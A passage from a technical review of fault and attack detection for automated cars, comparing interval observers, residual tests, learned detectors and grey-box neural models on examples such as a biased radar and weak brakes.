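To find a weak brake this way, the monitor needs a measurement of the braking delivered, not just the braking the network requested. Lan and colleagues add the fault directly to the control signal and assume the monitor can read the result. In a real car, the nearest equivalent is the measured acceleration, which lags behind the command. Their model has a lag of 0.5 s, while Liu and colleagues measured 1.08 s on real automated cars. One second after a command of −2 m/s², the two lags give speeds that differ by about 0.4 m/s. The designer would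 have to widen the limits to cover this error.

Only the second alarm rule caught the errors in the leader's radioed position and speed. Lan and colleagues explain that a large input error may barely change a network's output. For example, the gap should hardly affect this controller's output when it is holding its set speed. It was in that mode at the start, because the 40 m gap exceeded its desired distance of 38 m at 20 m/s.

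However, the earlier 2 s check of gap against relative speed would have caught these errors without a model of the network. The errors reached 5 m in gap and 1 m/s in relative speed and oscillated with a period of ten seconds, so they would have produced residuals of up to 5.9 m and 1.9 m respectively, far above the check's typical noise of 0.15 m. The command fault is therefore better evidence for including the network.

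### Other observers of this kind

Xiang's earlier cruise-control study assumed perfect measurements and showed only that the computed bounds contained the true positions, speeds and accelerations over 100 s. Its observer feeds the actual sensor readings into the auxiliary networks, so calculating the gains does not involve the network. Xiang points out that the method therefore suits networks of any size. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, used the same controller, added disturbances and measurement noise, and needed one gain matrix instead of Xiang's two. Lan still used the looser kind of bounds on the network.

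Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to steering in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*. A small network keeps a car in its lane at 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 400 m, and the observer bounds the car's position and heading in the lane. The method chooses the gains using the fact that the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1. This brings the network into the stability proof, whereas Lan and colleagues' treatment leaves it out.

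| Study | Task | Hidden neurons | Largest sensor error | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang | Cruise control | 20 | None | None |
| Lan | Cruise control | 20 | 0.001 | Sensors |
| Lan and colleagues | Cruise control | 30 | 0.001 | Command and sensors |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering | 10 | None | None |

The steering study shows how wide limits can hide a fault. On that bend, the curvature contributes about −2.1 m/s² to the equation for sideways motion, and the observer allows anything from −3 to −1 m/s². A steering offset of 0.2°, the size that van der Ploeg injected into the Prius, would add only 0.36 m/s². Its effect on the car's rotation also fits within the limits. The observer could not distinguish a car with this offset from a healthy car on a slightly different bend, however long it ran.

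A more recent study, *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (Ansari Bonab, Gedefaw and Khajenejad, 2026), has a similar problem with width. It simulates a follower that receives falsified radio messages about its leader's commands (false data injection, or FDI). The neural network estimates the falsification and is not the controller, so the study doesn't test bounds on a learned driver, but it does show how much sensor noise can degrade an interval observer. With noise, the typical error in the leader's estimated position, taken as the middle of the interval, rose from 2.8 to 65, presumably in metres, although the desired spacing was only 5 m.

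A likely reason is that the observer's equations use a measurement of the leader's speed but not of its position, so small speed errors can accumulate. Ansari Bonab and colleagues report that the spacing error rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with a controller that relies on such an inaccurate position estimate.

### When the limits are wrong, or the decision is

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if errors never exceed their limits, but the random errors of a real radar have no definite maximum. If the motorway car's three input errors are Gaussian and the limits are set at three standard deviations, an error exceeds its limit about 290 times an hour. Not every such error would cause an alarm, but each one voids the guarantee for that step. With limits of five standard deviations, this happens about once in 16 hours, but the command range grows to ±0.12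 m/s² for the gentle network and ±0.30 m/s² for the one that responds like the IDM. The ±0.30 m/s² range is as large as the fault in Lan and colleagues' test.

The leader's behaviour needs a limit too. Xiang assumes that its acceleration command stays between −3 and +2 m/s². Real cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, so the assumption would fail in an emergency stop. The observer might then report a sensor fault in a healthy car just when its sensors matter most. A lower limit of −10 m/s² would avoid this but make the predictions much less precise.

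Even perfect limits would not reveal a bad decision by an intact network. In the earlier emergency, the computed range includes the network's command of zero and the car holds its speed as predicted, so neither alarm rule triggers before the collision.

The state bounds can still help if the designer adds a separate definition of safety. Lan and colleagues compare the interval for the gap with a safe region. If the interval lies entirely inside the region, the gap is safe. If part of it lies outside, the gap may be unsafe or the bounds may just be too wide.

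The result depends on the region. With a minimum gap of 15 m, the warning in the emergency would come after about 3.9 s, and the car would have to brake immediately at 7.5 m/s² to avoid the collision. Lan suggests emergency braking whenever the predicted gap falls below the desired distance. As stated, this is too strict, because the controller aims for exactly that distance and would often be slightly below it. A useful limit would have to account for the closing speed, so the designer would be writing a rule for good driving, much like the car-following models.

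### Why a camera is different

All these observers rely on inputs with a physical meaning. If a radar reads 37.5 m with an error of at most 0.3 m, the gap is between 37.2 and 37.8 m. A network that turns camera images into commands may instead receive a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. An engineer can measure the camera's electronic noise and bound the resulting error in each pixel to a few brightness levels, but fog, low sun or a wet lens can change thousands of pixels by much more.

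Widening the limits to cover fog doesn't work. Suppose the leading car has a brightness of 60 in the image, the road has a brightness of 100, and fog can change a pixel's brightness by 40. If every pixel may vary by 40, the permitted images include one in which the leading car is as bright as the road and can't be seen. The correct command for that image might be to accelerate. A range of commands that covers both images would include nearly every command the network could sensibly give, so almost no fault would produce a command outside it.

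The range could be wide even if the limits on each pixel were narrow, because it would have to cover changes too slight for a person to see, which Wang and colleagues note can make even an advanced network give a wrong result. Computing the range exactly for a large image network would also require far more switches than the 30 in the cruise-control simulation.

The observer also has to predict the next measurement. This is easy for a radar, because the expected reading is the estimated gap. There is no comparable formula for a camera image, because the image also depends on the leader's colour, the light, the road surface and everything else in view.

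If the camera software reports a distance to the leader, the monitor can still compare it with the radar. The limit on the camera's error has to come from test drives, though, and may not hold in weather the tests didn't cover. Other researchers train a second network to recognize unfamiliar images. The monitor can also detect a corrupted computation by running a copy of the controller on the same image, but in fog both copies would issue the same wrong command.

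## Which faults look like normal driving?

A fault is undetectable if it produces the same measurements as some fault-free drive under permitted disturbances. These are the disturbances a healthy car may meet, such as ordinary sensor noise, hills, headwinds and anything the lead car might reasonably do. No program can distinguish the faulty drive from the fault-free one using those measurements, whatever its method or training data, because its input is the same in both cases. Other faults change the measurements, but so little that noise and ordinary variation hide them for a long time.

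### A radar that reads 5 m too long

The constant range bias from the motorway example is undetectable in the strict sense. With the linear ACC law in place of the learned controller, the biased radar makes the car accelerate at

a = k₁(d + 5 − t_h v) + k₂ vᵣ,

where d is the true gap. A healthy car would behave in the same way if its desired gap were 5 m shorter. With the batch-optimized gains of the Nashville SUV and a time gap of 1.5 s, the car takes about 20 s to move 5 m closer to the leader, and the closing speed stays below 0.35 m/s. It settles at a true gap of 32.5 m, or 1.3 s, which a healthy driver might well choose.

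The car's own signals are even less useful for detecting the fault, because they now match those of a healthy car 37.5 m behind its leader. They still match whenever the leader brakes or speeds up, because the reported range changes by the right amount. The only sign of the fault is the initial jump, which doesn't occur if the bias was already there when the car started, for instance because a workshop had fitted the radar badly.

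Someone who could measure the true gap from outside would have a better chance, because the missing 5 m matters more at low speed.

| Speed | Reported gap | True gap | True time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 37.5 m | 32.5 m | 1.30 s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | 1.25 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 17.5 m | 1.17 s |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 10 m | 1.00 s |

A healthy car set to 1.3 s would leave 13 m at 10 m/s, not 10 m.

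*Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (Keijzer and Ferrari, 2021) uses a narrower definition, in which a disturbance is stealthy if the readings are identical to those the same drive would have produced without it. The 5 m bias is visible by that standard because it raises the range reading by 5 m. But a detector can notice this only if it knows the true gap from some earlier moment. An observer that was running before the bias began could carry that gap forward by adding up the relative speeds, but one that started later could not.

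Their detector monitors a car that measures its gap and speed relative to the leader, measures its own speed and acceleration, and receives the leader's command by radio. They prove that if the relative speed is correct, the detector can estimate errors in any of the other signals. The proof leaves out sensor noise, and the estimate remains uncertain because the follower does not know exactly how the leader responds to its own commands. Errors are completely undetectable only if they affect several signals, including the relative speed, and the resulting readings together match something the leader could have done.

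Some faults are invisible only because the detector's model leaves something out. *Risk Assessment for Connected Vehicles under Stealthy Attacks on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Networks* (Yang, Murguia and Lv, 2021) gives an example from a similar platoon. If the radioed command is wrong, the follower acts on it, and a standard estimator uses the same wrong command to predict the follower's motion. The prediction matches the motion, so the error leaves no trace. To expose it, the paper adds the relative speed and the leader's acceleration to the model. The detector can then use radar to compare the leader's actual motion with the radioed command.

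### A drift of 5 cm a second

Suppose the range reading drifts upwards by 0.05 m every second. Over 2 s this adds 0.1 m, which is less than the check's typical noise of 0.15 m. Over 20 s it adds 1 m. The two range readings contribute about 0.14 m of noise and the 200 relative-speed readings in between contribute another 0.14 m, for a combined error of 0.2 m. The drift is five standard deviations from zero, so a 20 s window is long enough to detect it.

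A Kalman filter that predicts the range from the relative speed gives a similar answer if the test accumulates evidence over time. The drift shifts the filter's residual by only half a standard deviation. A fixed limit of five standard deviations would take about eight hours on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM with the settings used earlier would take about 20 s.

But the relative speed may also have an error. If the designers accept a calibration offset of 0.05 m/s as normal, a steady range reading and a relative speed reading of −0.05 m/s have two possible explanations. Either the range reading is drifting while the car slowly gets closer to its leader, or the gap is constant and the radar's relative speed is slightly off. A longer window doesn't help, because the range drift grows at the same rate as the distance error from adding up the speed offset over time. After 100 s the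 drift has grown into the 5 m bias without setting off an alarm.

More data helps only against errors that average out. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, a fault that shifts the residual by a tenth of a standard deviation will shift the average of 2,500 readings, or about four minutes of data, by five standard errors. A calibration offset or a heavy load lasts for the whole trip, and its effect doesn't shrink with averaging.

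Yang and colleagues build this tolerance into the alarm limit. They assume that noise stays within certain bounds, work out which residuals this noise could produce, and enclose them all in the smallest ellipsoid they can find. The monitor raises an alarm only when the residual leaves the ellipsoid. Like an interval observer, it avoids false alarms but misses every fault whose residual stays inside.

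### How far an undetected error can grow

A missed fault matters less if its effect is certain to stay small. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates the worst case for a missed fault under two tests on a Kalman filter's residual. The chi-squared test raises an alarm when the combined number z exceeds a limit α. The CUSUM test adds up z − b over time, where b is somewhat larger than the average of z in normal operation, which equals the number of measurements.

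A sensor error can keep z just below α indefinitely without triggering the chi-squared test. To stay below the CUSUM's limit, the error must keep the long-run average of z at or below b. Since z grows with the square of the residual, the bound on the resulting estimation error is √(α/b) times as large under the chi-squared test as under the CUSUM. In a simulated chemical reactor with three measurements, α was 9.83 and b was 6, so the bound was 1.28 times as large.

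Both tests in that simulation had a false-alarm rate of 2% per reading, which would give the motorway car 720 false alarms an hour. A limit of five standard deviations on a single residual corresponds to α = 25. With b = 1.5, the factor is then about 4, so adding up the evidence helps much more when false alarms have to be rare.

The bounds hold only if the system is stable without feedback, meaning that errors die away unless something sustains them. The gap to the leader does not meet this condition because it is the sum of all past relative speeds, so an error in it stays. In the Kalman filter for the range, a residual that stays just inside five standard deviations could push the estimate away from the true gap by about 0.5 m per second. The CUSUM test reduces this to about 0.12 m per second, but neither test limits the total error.

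These figures are for an error that exactly cancels the sensor noise, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. An ordinary drift of 0.5 m/s would leave the noise in place and exceed the fixed limit within about two seconds. For accidental faults, the worst case mainly shows that the range can be wrong even when the detector raises no alarm.

An undetected error is dangerous if it can cause a collision. Yang and colleagues calculate an outer boundary around all the gaps, speeds and accelerations that a car could reach without triggering the monitor. If no state inside the boundary is a collision, the car is safe from undetected errors in the radioed command, as long as the model and the noise bounds are right. If the boundary includes a collision, the result is inconclusive, because the boundary also contains states that the car can't reach without triggering the monitor.

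Keijzer and Ferrari found a collision of this kind in a simulation of two cars at about 30 km/h. The observer estimated the errors correctly, but the residuals stayed below their limits and the following car hit the lead car at low relative speed. To guarantee no false alarms, the limits had to allow for noise and for uncertainty in the lead car's response. A more accurate model would have allowed tighter limits.

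### When feedback hides the fault

Three features of ordinary driving make faults hard to see. Feedback is probably the most troublesome, because a good controller is supposed to cancel disturbances. In the linear ACC law, a brake that delivers 60% of the command has the same effect as multiplying both gains by 0.6 whenever the car slows down. With the particle-filter values for the Nashville SUV, k₁ falls from 0.035 to 0.021 and k₂ from 0.22 to 0.13. The reduced k₁ is still within the range that three fitting methods gave for the same car when healthy, and the reduced k₂ is only slightly below its range, so the car seems from its motion to have a gentler cruise control.

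A learned controller may hide the fault even better. Developers often randomly vary the simulated car during training so that the network can handle differences between vehicles. A network trained with weak brakes may learn to command more braking when the car slows too little, so the car's motion looks normal.

The remedy is to monitor the control effort as well as the motion. For the same deceleration, the car with the weak brake needs a command 67% larger than a healthy car, while an extra 200 kg of load raises the required command by only 12%. Hills can have a larger effect on any one stop, but the uphill and downhill errors largely cancel over many stops. Averaging over a whole trip could therefore distinguish a weak brake from extra load, but the result would arrive after the trip instead of within seconds.

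Monitoring the effort does not detect the biased radar, because once the car has settled at 32.5 m, its command is zero, the same as in a healthy car.

### When steady driving hides the fault

A brake fault has no effect until the car brakes. Some sensor faults also show only when the driving changes. Suppose the radar reads 10% too long, so a true gap of 34.1 m appears as 37.5 m. While the gap is constant, the range and relative speed readings agree. If the reported gap then grows by 10 m over 20 s, integrating the relative speed gives only 9.1 m, and the 0.9 m difference is more than four times the noise.

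Waiting for a manoeuvre that reveals the fault is harmless unless that manoeuvre is an emergency. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, it stops in 39 m. A follower whose brakes can manage only 60% of that deceleration needs 65 m. That leaves about 11 m of the original 37.5 m gap for the delay before braking starts, and the follower covers 11 m in less than half a second. Liu and colleagues measured automated cars whose brakes took about a second to respond, so a follower with that delay would crash even if its detector recognized the fault at once.

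Alternatively, the car can test its own brakes. If they responded instantly, two seconds of gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² would be enough for the CUSUM to find the weak brake. A realistic lag would add a second or two. Comparing the deceleration with the car's behaviour just before the test would remove most of the effect of a hill. However, the test lowers the speed by about 1 m/s, and a following car may amplify the change, as the Nashville SUV seems to do, so it would be sensible to test on an empty road before the car joins dense traffic.

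### When healthy cars differ

The car with the biased radar has a time gap of 1.3 s, which could be normal. The healthy automated cars in the earlier examples had time-gap settings from 0.5 to 1.5 s, and human drivers vary even more. A monitor that has to accept all of these as normal cannot flag this car as faulty.

An independent measurement of the gap avoids the problem, because the detector no longer has to infer a sensor fault from the driving style. For example, a camera can estimate the gap from how wide the leader appears in the image. If the software assumes a width of 1.8 m but the leader is actually 1.9 m wide, the estimate at 37.5 m is about 2 m too short. The camera can therefore reveal a sensor bias of 5 m, but not one of 1 or 2 m.

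A second sensor costs money and can also be faulty. If the camera and the radar disagree, the car can detect that one of them is wrong but can't identify which. Dirt or a minor collision can also affect both.

### What learned detectors caught and missed

*Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a detector could recognize misbehaving cars from their speed alone. Its simulation covered about 3 km of a US interstate on which a fifth of the vehicles used adaptive cruise control. Some of these occasionally braked for no reason, at up to 1 m/s² for up to 10 s.

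The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained only on healthy traffic, so it should reconstruct unusual driving badly. Gunter and colleagues set the alarm limit at the largest reconstruction error in the training data. They tested three strengths of braking at three levels of congestion, and the detector caught fewer than 3% of the altered cars in eight of the nine cases. It caught 11% in the ninth, which combined the strongest braking with light traffic. It wrongly flagged between 0 and 2% of healthy vehicles, and they point out that even 2% would mean thousands of vehicles a day on a busy road.

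A car's speed alone doesn't show whether it braked because of a fault or because of the car ahead. When one car was made to brake to a standstill, the detector flagged both that car and the vehicles that had to stop behind it. With data from every vehicle, an analyst could pick out the car at the front of the queue, but with data from only half, it was unclear whether the faulty car was among those observed.

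Faults are easier to tell from normal driving in the motorway car because it also measures the gap to the car ahead. If it brakes at 1 m/s² while the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the linear ACC law immediately gives a driving-behaviour residual of about 1 m/s².

Gunter and colleagues also overrode the acceleration commands in a real Toyota RAV4 on a closed road. Two detectors that check the order and frequency of messages on the car's internal network missed nearly all of the false commands, because neither checks message contents. A vehicle-response check would have missed them too, since the car followed the commands, so detecting this kind of fault calls for the controller-output residual.

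*Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result. The detector is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to imitate normal driving while another learns to tell the imitations from the original data. To judge a new recording, the detector searches for the closest imitation and measures how much the two differ. With 2 s of data, it caught every altered sample and had an overall accuracy of 86%. Accuracy was highest with 6 s of data, at 91%.

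The detector misclassified 14% of the samples, and all of these errors were false alarms. The published figures fit a test with equal numbers of healthy and altered samples, so the detector flagged about 28% of the healthy ones. Li, Shang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder based on Gunter and colleagues' work.

| Detector | Altered driving caught | Healthy driving flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Gunter and colleagues | 0–11% of vehicles | 0–2% of vehicles |
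| Autoencoder, Li, Shang and colleagues | 100% of samples | About 79% of samples |
| Generative network, 2 s of data | 100% of samples | About 28% of samples |

The autoencoder went from missing nearly everything to flagging nearly everything, so the choice of alarm limit probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The test conditions also differed. The generative network received the gap and acceleration as well as the speed, and it only had to learn the traffic of 20 simulated cars on a ring road. The changes were also larger, with random errors in acceleration that were typically 2 m/s² or more in one scenario. The other scenarios used random errors in the gap and relative speed or a delay of one second. No scenario included a constant bias or a slow drift.

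A detector that makes one decision every 2 s and flags 28% of healthy samples raises about 500 false alarms an hour. Even if one sample in a hundred came from a faulty car, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

False alarms matter a great deal in the design that Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) propose in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*. They note that many cruise-control systems pass the measured speed through a Kalman filter, which engineers sometimes credit with protecting against false readings. They argue that the filter does so only up to a certain size of error and copes less well with gradual changes. A filter that only smooths its input cannot stop a lasting error. With the gain of 0.095 from the earlier example, 63% of a constant speed error reaches the estimate within one second and 95% within three.

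Ben Othmane and colleagues therefore add a separate learned detector, whose alarm switches the car to emergency braking. Their proof that this helps to prevent collisions assumes that the detector is accurate and fast enough, which the two earlier studies give reason to doubt. At the generative network's false-alarm rate, the car would brake hard hundreds of times an hour. Adding half a second to the time gap would be a much less disruptive response to a doubtful alarm. If the extra half second were permanent, it would also make up for the 5 m range bias at any speed above 10 m/s, even if the bias went undetected.

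## What changes when the vehicle model is learned from data?

The best physical model in Liu and colleagues' tests still had a typical error of 0.3 m/s² on real cars. A model trained on recordings of the car may be more accurate, but it still only predicts how the car will respond to a command, so it can't reveal bad driving decisions either.

Besides accuracy, another reason to learn the model is that accurate physical models of complex systems are expensive to develop and become less reliable as the system ages or its surroundings change (Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta, 2021, *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*). The paper's example is a resistor whose resistance varies with temperature, so a check based on its nominal value raises false alarms in a healthy circuit. Worn tyres could likewise cause false alarms in a check based on the bicycle model.

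### Learning everything, or only the error

In a fully learned design, a program looks for relations between recorded signals without any equations. Khorasgani and colleagues' program builds learned parity relations by trying to predict each signal from the others. At each step it adds the signal that most improves the prediction, and it stops when the prediction is accurate enough.

They tested this on a simulation of four connected water tanks, using eight measured signals and the running total of each. The program found four relations that explained more than 99% of the variation in their target. One linked the total inflow to the first tank with the tank's pressure and its total outflow, which is in effect the rule that water entering a tank must either stay there or leave. The residual from this relation reacted to a slow leak, but the residual from a relation between two tank pressures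 and the flow between them did not, because a leak doesn't change how pressure drives the flow. Given the radar's range and the running total of its relative speed, the same search would probably find the radar check used earlier for the motorway car.

Another design keeps the physical model and learns only its error. In 2024, Abdo, Malek and colleagues, in *AVMON*, applied it to detecting false sensor data on a small remote-controlled car, a drone and simulated vehicles. An extended Kalman filter makes the first prediction, and a neural network with three hidden layers predicts how far off the filter will be:

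r = measurement − filter's prediction − predicted error.

They also used an optimization program to tune the filter's noise settings. The table gives the position errors on a closed circuit and a straight track.

| Version | Average error, circuit | Largest error, circuit | Average error, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m |
| Filter with tuned settings | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m |
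| Tuned filter with learned correction | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m |

The filter was accurate on the straight, so nearly all the correction's benefit came in the turns. To avoid false alarms on this circuit, a fixed limit on the position error would have to be about 9 m with the filter alone, but only half a metre with the correction. When the researchers added errors to a ground vehicle's position readings, AVMON detected errors of less than 1 m. SAVIOR, an earlier detector that combines an extended Kalman filter with a CUSUM test, detected only those above 5 m.

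In drone tests, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%, while SAVIOR matched that detection rate only with a false-positive rate above 30%. Even AVMON's rate could be too high for a car. If the rate applies to each reading, 1% would give the motorway car 360 false alarms an hour.

*A Dependable Actuator and Sensor Health Monitoring System* (Zabihi, 2023) runs a physical estimator and a learned one side by side, and a decision module picks the more reliable estimate. The thesis applies this method to the lateral acceleration sensor and the traction motor of an electric test car. In road experiments, the combination outperformed either estimator alone.

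### Building a network from a list of equations

When engineers know from physics which quantities affect each other, but not the exact equations, they can connect the network's parts to match those relationships and learn the equations from data. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) describes this design.

The method starts with a list of which quantities appear in which equation. For the motorway car's own speed on a level road, four statements are enough:

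- The acceleration depends on the command and the speed.
- The speed is the running total of the acceleration.
- The speed sensor reads the speed.
- The accelerometer reads the acceleration.

The true speed and acceleration are unknown, while the command and the two sensor readings are known. A graph algorithm then looks for the smallest groups of equations that have one more equation than unknowns, because the extra equation can serve as a check. Any three of the four statements form such a group, with three equations and two unknowns, so there are four groups. Three give the pairwise checks in the earlier isolation table, and the fourth, which leaves out the running total, uses the command and both sensors together.

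In each group, the designer sets one equation aside for the comparison and uses the others to calculate the unknowns in order. For the first group, the command and the current speed give the acceleration, the acceleration gives the next speed, and the speed gives the expected sensor reading. A neural network g replaces the unknown formula for the acceleration:

v̂(k+1) = v̂(k) + 0.1 g(v̂(k), u(k))

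r(k) = y(k) − v̂(k)

Here v̂ is the predicted speed, u the command and y the speed reading. The model is a recurrent network because each prediction feeds into the next. Only g is learned, and the rest is fixed arithmetic. The network never receives the accelerometer's reading, so a fault in that sensor can't affect this residual unless the controller uses the reading.

Finally, a training program adjusts g until the predicted speed matches the recorded speed in fault-free driving as closely as possible. Jung's method needs no examples of faults, which is a considerable advantage because faults are rare and each can take many forms.

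Jung first tested the method on a simulation of two water tanks, with seven residuals. When the upper tank leaked, two residuals clearly reacted. The only equations they shared were the tank's water balance and the flow sensor at its outlet, so the program narrowed the fault down to a leak or a faulty sensor. A third residual, which used the water balance but not the flow sensor, should also have reacted but did not. Jung suspects that its model was too inaccurate. If it had reacted, the program would have ruled out the sensor, leaving only the leak.

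### From water tanks to a real engine

*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) applied the method to the air path of a car engine on a test bench. "Grey-box" means that part of the model comes from physics and the rest from data. Earlier researchers had used similar networks to diagnose an evaporator in a sugar-beet factory, and Jung's contribution was to automate their design for an engine.

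The engine model has 94 equations and 90 unknowns. The software found 144 candidate groups of equations, but only 17 could be used to calculate every changing quantity by adding up its rate of change, as the speed equation above does. The others required at least one derivative, which amplifies sensor noise. Jung trained the networks on 19 fault-free 30-second stretches of data, less than ten minutes in total, from an engine following a standard driving cycle.

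In the fault tests, the engine's control unit received sensor readings that were up to 20% too high or too low. Each residual was best at detecting faults in the sensor it predicted, and some hardly reacted to faults in other sensors. The pattern across four residuals distinguished most of the faults from one another. A leak in the intake manifold looked much like a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor, probably because both affect the same part of the engine. A CUSUM test also revealed some faults that were barely visible in single readings.

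The residuals had a small constant offset, probably because the networks started from incorrect initial values. Jung suggests calculating the median residual at the beginning of each recording, assuming no fault is present yet, and subtracting it. In the motorway car, this would also remove the effect of a constant bias already present when the car started.

### Conditions missing from the training data

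A physical formula often stays roughly right outside the conditions in which engineers measured its parameters, but a learned model may not. Zabihi's learned estimator shows why, because it simply averages stored examples:

prediction = Σ wⱼ yⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(−(x − xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here x is the current input, xⱼ is a stored input, and yⱼ is the response recorded with it. The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and σ determines how quickly an example's influence falls with its distance from x.

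Suppose the motorway car has stored examples only for commands between 0 and −2 m/s², with σ = 0.5 m/s². If the controller commands −6 m/s², the examples near −2 m/s² get almost all the weight, so the model predicts a deceleration of about 2 m/s². A car with no fault brakes at 6 m/s², so the residual is about 4 m/s². Zabihi's system uses only examples within a set distance of the current input, and it can fall back on the physical estimator when there are none.

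Jung warns that an alarm from a learned model may mean either a fault or an operating mode that the training data did not cover. Lubiniecki (2025), in *MPC-Based Vehicle Trajectory Tracking Using Machine Learning for Parameter Optimization*, appears to have found a case of such an uncovered mode. Lubiniecki used classifiers rather than residuals, training four types of neural network to classify a simulated car as healthy or faulty from 12 signals, including the steering command, the pedal positions and the distance from the planned path. The training data came from 80 laps of five racetracks, some with a healthy car and others with extra weight, a steering offset or a grinding brake disc.

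On two of the three test tracks, the networks were right at least 98% of the time in every condition. At Hockenheim, they correctly classified the healthy car in only 95.7% to 97.4% of readings, and they consistently raised false alarms in one sharp, slow corner. Slow corners were probably too rare in the training data, because most corners on a racetrack are fast.

Even the 98% figure comes from a favourable test. The test tracks were also in the training data, mostly with the same cornering limits, and Lubiniecki compared the networks at the alarm threshold that gave the lowest combined error rate in the test itself.

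Lubiniecki also tested the networks on a puncture, on wind and on wrong parameters in the controller's vehicle model, none of which were in the training data. The four network types differed little on the faults they were trained on but more on these. Treating wind as a fault makes sense if the aim is to notice anything that pushes the car off its path, but a detector that reports crosswinds as defects would be a nuisance on a motorway.

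More varied training data can help, but no set of recordings covers everything a car may meet on the road. Abdo and colleagues found that their learned correction could compensate for wind and rain, and it produced far fewer false alarms than SAVIOR in simulated bad weather. They acknowledge that its accuracy may drop in completely new conditions.

### Withholding judgement

A detector can also try to recognize unfamiliar conditions and give no verdict. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, train several networks on the same fault-free data, each from different random starting values. Every network predicts both a value and a variance, and the detector combines them:

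total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted values.

The first part represents noise, which would remain no matter how much data the engineers collected. The second part measures how much the networks disagree, and they tend to disagree most where training data were scarce.

Suppose the controller commands −2 m/s² and three networks predict accelerations of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 m/s², each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The combined standard deviation is 0.13 m/s². Mohammadi and colleagues set the alarm limit at 2.58 standard deviations, or 0.33 m/s² here. The weak brake's residual of 0.8 m/s² triggers the alarm.

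On an unfamiliar road surface, the same networks might predict −1, −2 and −3 m/s². The combined standard deviation would then be 0.82 m/s² and the residual limit 2.1 m/s², so the detector would miss the weak brake. Mohammadi and colleagues add a separate limit on the networks' disagreement so that the detector doesn't treat a residual within its limit as evidence that the vehicle is healthy. When the disagreement exceeds this second limit, the detector reports "out of range" regardless of the residual.

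They tested this filter on two simulated water tanks, the system that injects urea into a truck's exhaust, and the air path of a car engine. The table shows average rates per reading. A false alarm here means a residual reacted to a fault it should ignore, and a miss means it failed to react to one it should detect. All the results use the varying alarm limit.

| System | False alarms, no filter | False alarms, with filter | Misses, no filter | Misses, with filter |
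|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks (simulated) | 9.1% | 2.2% | 23% | 44% |
| Truck exhaust | 4.7% | 4.0% | 64% | 73% |
| Car engine | 0.7% | 0.4% | 58% | 67% |

The filter reduced false alarms in all three systems, but it also discarded many readings that contained real faults. Mohammadi and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because their combined measure of diagnostic errors improved in all three. Most faults last long enough to give the detector many chances, so it can miss a reading and still catch the fault. In an emergency stop, however, the motorway car may have only a few seconds of useful readings.

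In recordings without any fault, the filter made almost no difference. For the engine, the false-alarm rate was 0.5% with or without it. The varying limit helped much more, since the rate was 2.5% with a fixed limit. Perhaps the filter had little effect because the fault-free test recordings were too similar to the training data. If so, the study provides little evidence of how well the filter would work on a fault-free car on an unfamiliar road.

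The filter can discard real faults because a fault can produce signals that don't occur in the training data. Suppose a network receives the brake command and the accelerometer reading. A strong command with weak deceleration never occurs in fault-free training data, so the filter may reject the reading that would reveal the weak brake. If the network receives only the command and the predicted speed, its inputs look normal and the fault appears in the residual.

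Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliar conditions. If an input had little influence during training, changing it may have little effect on any of the networks' predictions, so they still agree. For example, networks trained only in mild weather may give the same wrong prediction in frost. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training inputs, would detect the unusual temperature. It gave a lower overall error than the group of networks for the tanks and the truck, but the networks did better on the engine. Such boundaries become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

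The noise estimate can also hide faults. If the training recordings include cars with different loads but the network doesn't receive the load as an input, it treats the differences as noise, and the limit widens for every car. Adding a load sensor as an input would allow a narrower limit. Designers could also cap the limit at the smallest fault they need to detect, and report no result whenever the calculated limit exceeds the cap.

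### Learning the wrong connection

In fault-free driving, many signals rise and fall together, so a network can predict one of them from several others. Training rewards accurate predictions whether or not they are based on the physical cause, and this can prevent the detector from identifying which component is faulty.

Suppose a designer wants to compare the command with the speed sensor but also gives the network the accelerometer reading, because it improves the prediction slightly. In a healthy car, the command and the accelerometer reading match, so the network might learn to average them. With the weak brake and a command of −2 m/s², it would predict −1.6 m/s² while the car slows at 1.2 m/s². The error is 0.4 m/s², half of what it would be if the network used only the command. An accelerometer bias of 0.5 m/s² would also shift the prediction by 0.25 m/s², although this residual should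 not be affected by accelerometer faults.

Jung's design prevents this mistake by leaving out the accelerometer, but it can't rule out misleading correlations among the remaining inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues also built their networks from the physical equations, yet one of their water-tank residuals kept raising alarms for a partly blocked outlet pipe, which it should have ignored. They think the network learned a correlation that doesn't reflect how the system works. Their uncertainty estimates did not suppress the alarms.

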